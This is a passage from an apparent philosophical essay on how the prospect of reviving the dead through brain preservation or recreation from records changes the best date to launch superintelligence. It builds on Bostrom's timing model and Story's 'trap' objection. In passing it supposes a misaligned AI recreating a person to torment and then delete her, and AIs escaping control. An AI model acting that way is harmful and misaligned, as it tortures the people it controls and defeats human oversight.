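If the dead are equally likely to return whether the launch succeeds or fails, recreation barely affects the best date, because it makes early death and a failed launch less serious by the same proportion. The argument for delay therefore works only if c is well above d.

If recreating Anna is possible at all, it probably requires a record of her. A distant civilisation would have no such record, so it could match her mind only by chance, and on the usual psychological view of personal identity a chance match would not be her. If a chance match did count as her, the launch date would hardly matter to her, since a match might exist somewhere anyway.

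A misaligned AI on Earth would not have that problem, but it would need a reason to give her a good life. If it only wanted to study human history, it could run her through her worst years and then delete her. Most people would think a successful launch more promising, because there would still be people who loved her and had some influence over what happened next.

Other civilisations could also be a reason for caution. One of Bostrom's readers argued that they exist whatever we do, so they matter even on the person-affecting view, and that launching an AI likely to escape control would treat them badly. Bostrom agreed that the subject is important, but replied that speed might matter to them too, since a civilisation that delays may never produce a superintelligence. His views on this are tentative, and the exchange gives no clear reason to prefer an earlier or a later date.

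### When coming back would be worse than death

A person could also return to a life she would rather not have. Story (2022), in *Cryonics*, raises this as an objection to brain preservation. He defines a trap as a situation in which someone's life will never again be worth living and she can no longer choose to end it. Technology might keep a revived patient alive for centuries with severe dementia, or researchers might refuse to let her die because she is a rare specimen from the twenty-first century.

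In his worst case, a company uploads her to a virtual world that she finds unbearable, and keeps her there because her activity makes money. The world runs a thousand times faster than ours, so 50 years outside are 50,000 years for her, about 36 times the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model. If each of those years were as bad as a good year is good, a one-in-700 chance of this outcome would cancel out a 5% chance of a good return.

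Story concludes that declining preservation is arguably the safer choice, because an ordinary death cannot lead to a trap. That is true only if nobody can recreate people from records. Someone who declines preservation can't rule out being recreated by burning her diaries, because she can't delete every message she sent to other people.

If cruel recreation is possible, refusing preservation doesn't fully protect a person from it, and who controls the technology matters even more. Suppose the chance of being brought back to a good life is 5%, and a bad launch carries a 1% chance of being brought back to a life ten times as bad as a good life is good. The best wait then rises from 1.1 years to 1.9. The threat strengthens the case for delay if cruel recreation comes mainly from bad launches and waiting makes those less likely. If it is just as likely after a launch that everyone considers a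 success, a dead person may have no reason to hope for a successful launch.

Turchin suggests a stranger answer, in which kind AIs could rescue a victim by making many copies of her mind as it is at each moment of her torment. She could not tell which copy she was, and nearly all of them would next find themselves somewhere pleasant. He calls the idea controversial and says it would need changes to avoid causing more suffering than it prevents.

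The torturer's computer would keep running. On most views of identity, the mind inside it would go on suffering while many other people, who remembered the torture, lived in freedom. The rescue works only if identical minds are one person, who can expect to continue as any of them. Even then, the copies would have to experience the victim's pain to match her. Preventing the cruel AI would be much better.

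### Bostrom's reason for leaving this out

Bostrom divides the considerations about timing into mundane and arcane. The mundane ones are those most educated people would not find outlandish once they accepted that superintelligence was possible. The arcane ones include the simulation hypothesis, aliens, trade between superintelligences and digital minds with moral status. He thinks these are important but hard to analyse, and worries that they would obscure simpler points.

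He also mentions in a footnote that once they are included, a person's expected lifespan may be infinite with or without superintelligence. Comparing expected years would then be useless, but she could instead compare her chances of being alive after the launch, as in the earlier case of unlimited life. With a 50% return probability, the best wait by that measure is 6.8 years, close to the 7.4 years in the table.

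Leaving recreation out still amounts to giving it a probability of zero. This makes little difference to Bostrom's figures for anyone who puts c at 5% or less, but a large difference for anyone who puts it at 50%. Someone who puts it that high should not take Bostrom's waiting times as advice about their own interests.

Bostrom does not list brain preservation among the arcane considerations, and it seems no more outlandish than regrowing an Alzheimer's patient's neurons, which he counts as mundane.

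### Relying on preservation alone

Someone who finds recreation from records too speculative can reject it and still accept the rest of the argument. A preserved brain contains far more information about a person than any archive, and repairing it would bring back the same person under most theories of identity.

Preservation also depends less on the kindness of people not yet born. A customer can pay an organisation to store her and arrange her revival, and reviving her would not require anyone to simulate a painful century of history. But that organisation, or a successor, must last until revival is possible, whereas recreation from records would not depend on the survival of any one organisation.

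The preservation customer in the earlier example had a 7.5% chance of return. In the extended model, that chance lengthens her best wait from eight months to about 16 months. If she could be sure of a good preservation and safe storage, her chance would rise to the doctors' estimate of 25%, and her best wait would be 3.2 years. So preservation alone supports a modest delay, far shorter than the decades supported by near-certain recreation.

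The prospect of recreation currently supports almost no delay for the world as a whole. If 1% of the people who die were preserved, each with a 7.5% chance of return, the average chance of return among all who die would be less than one in a thousand.
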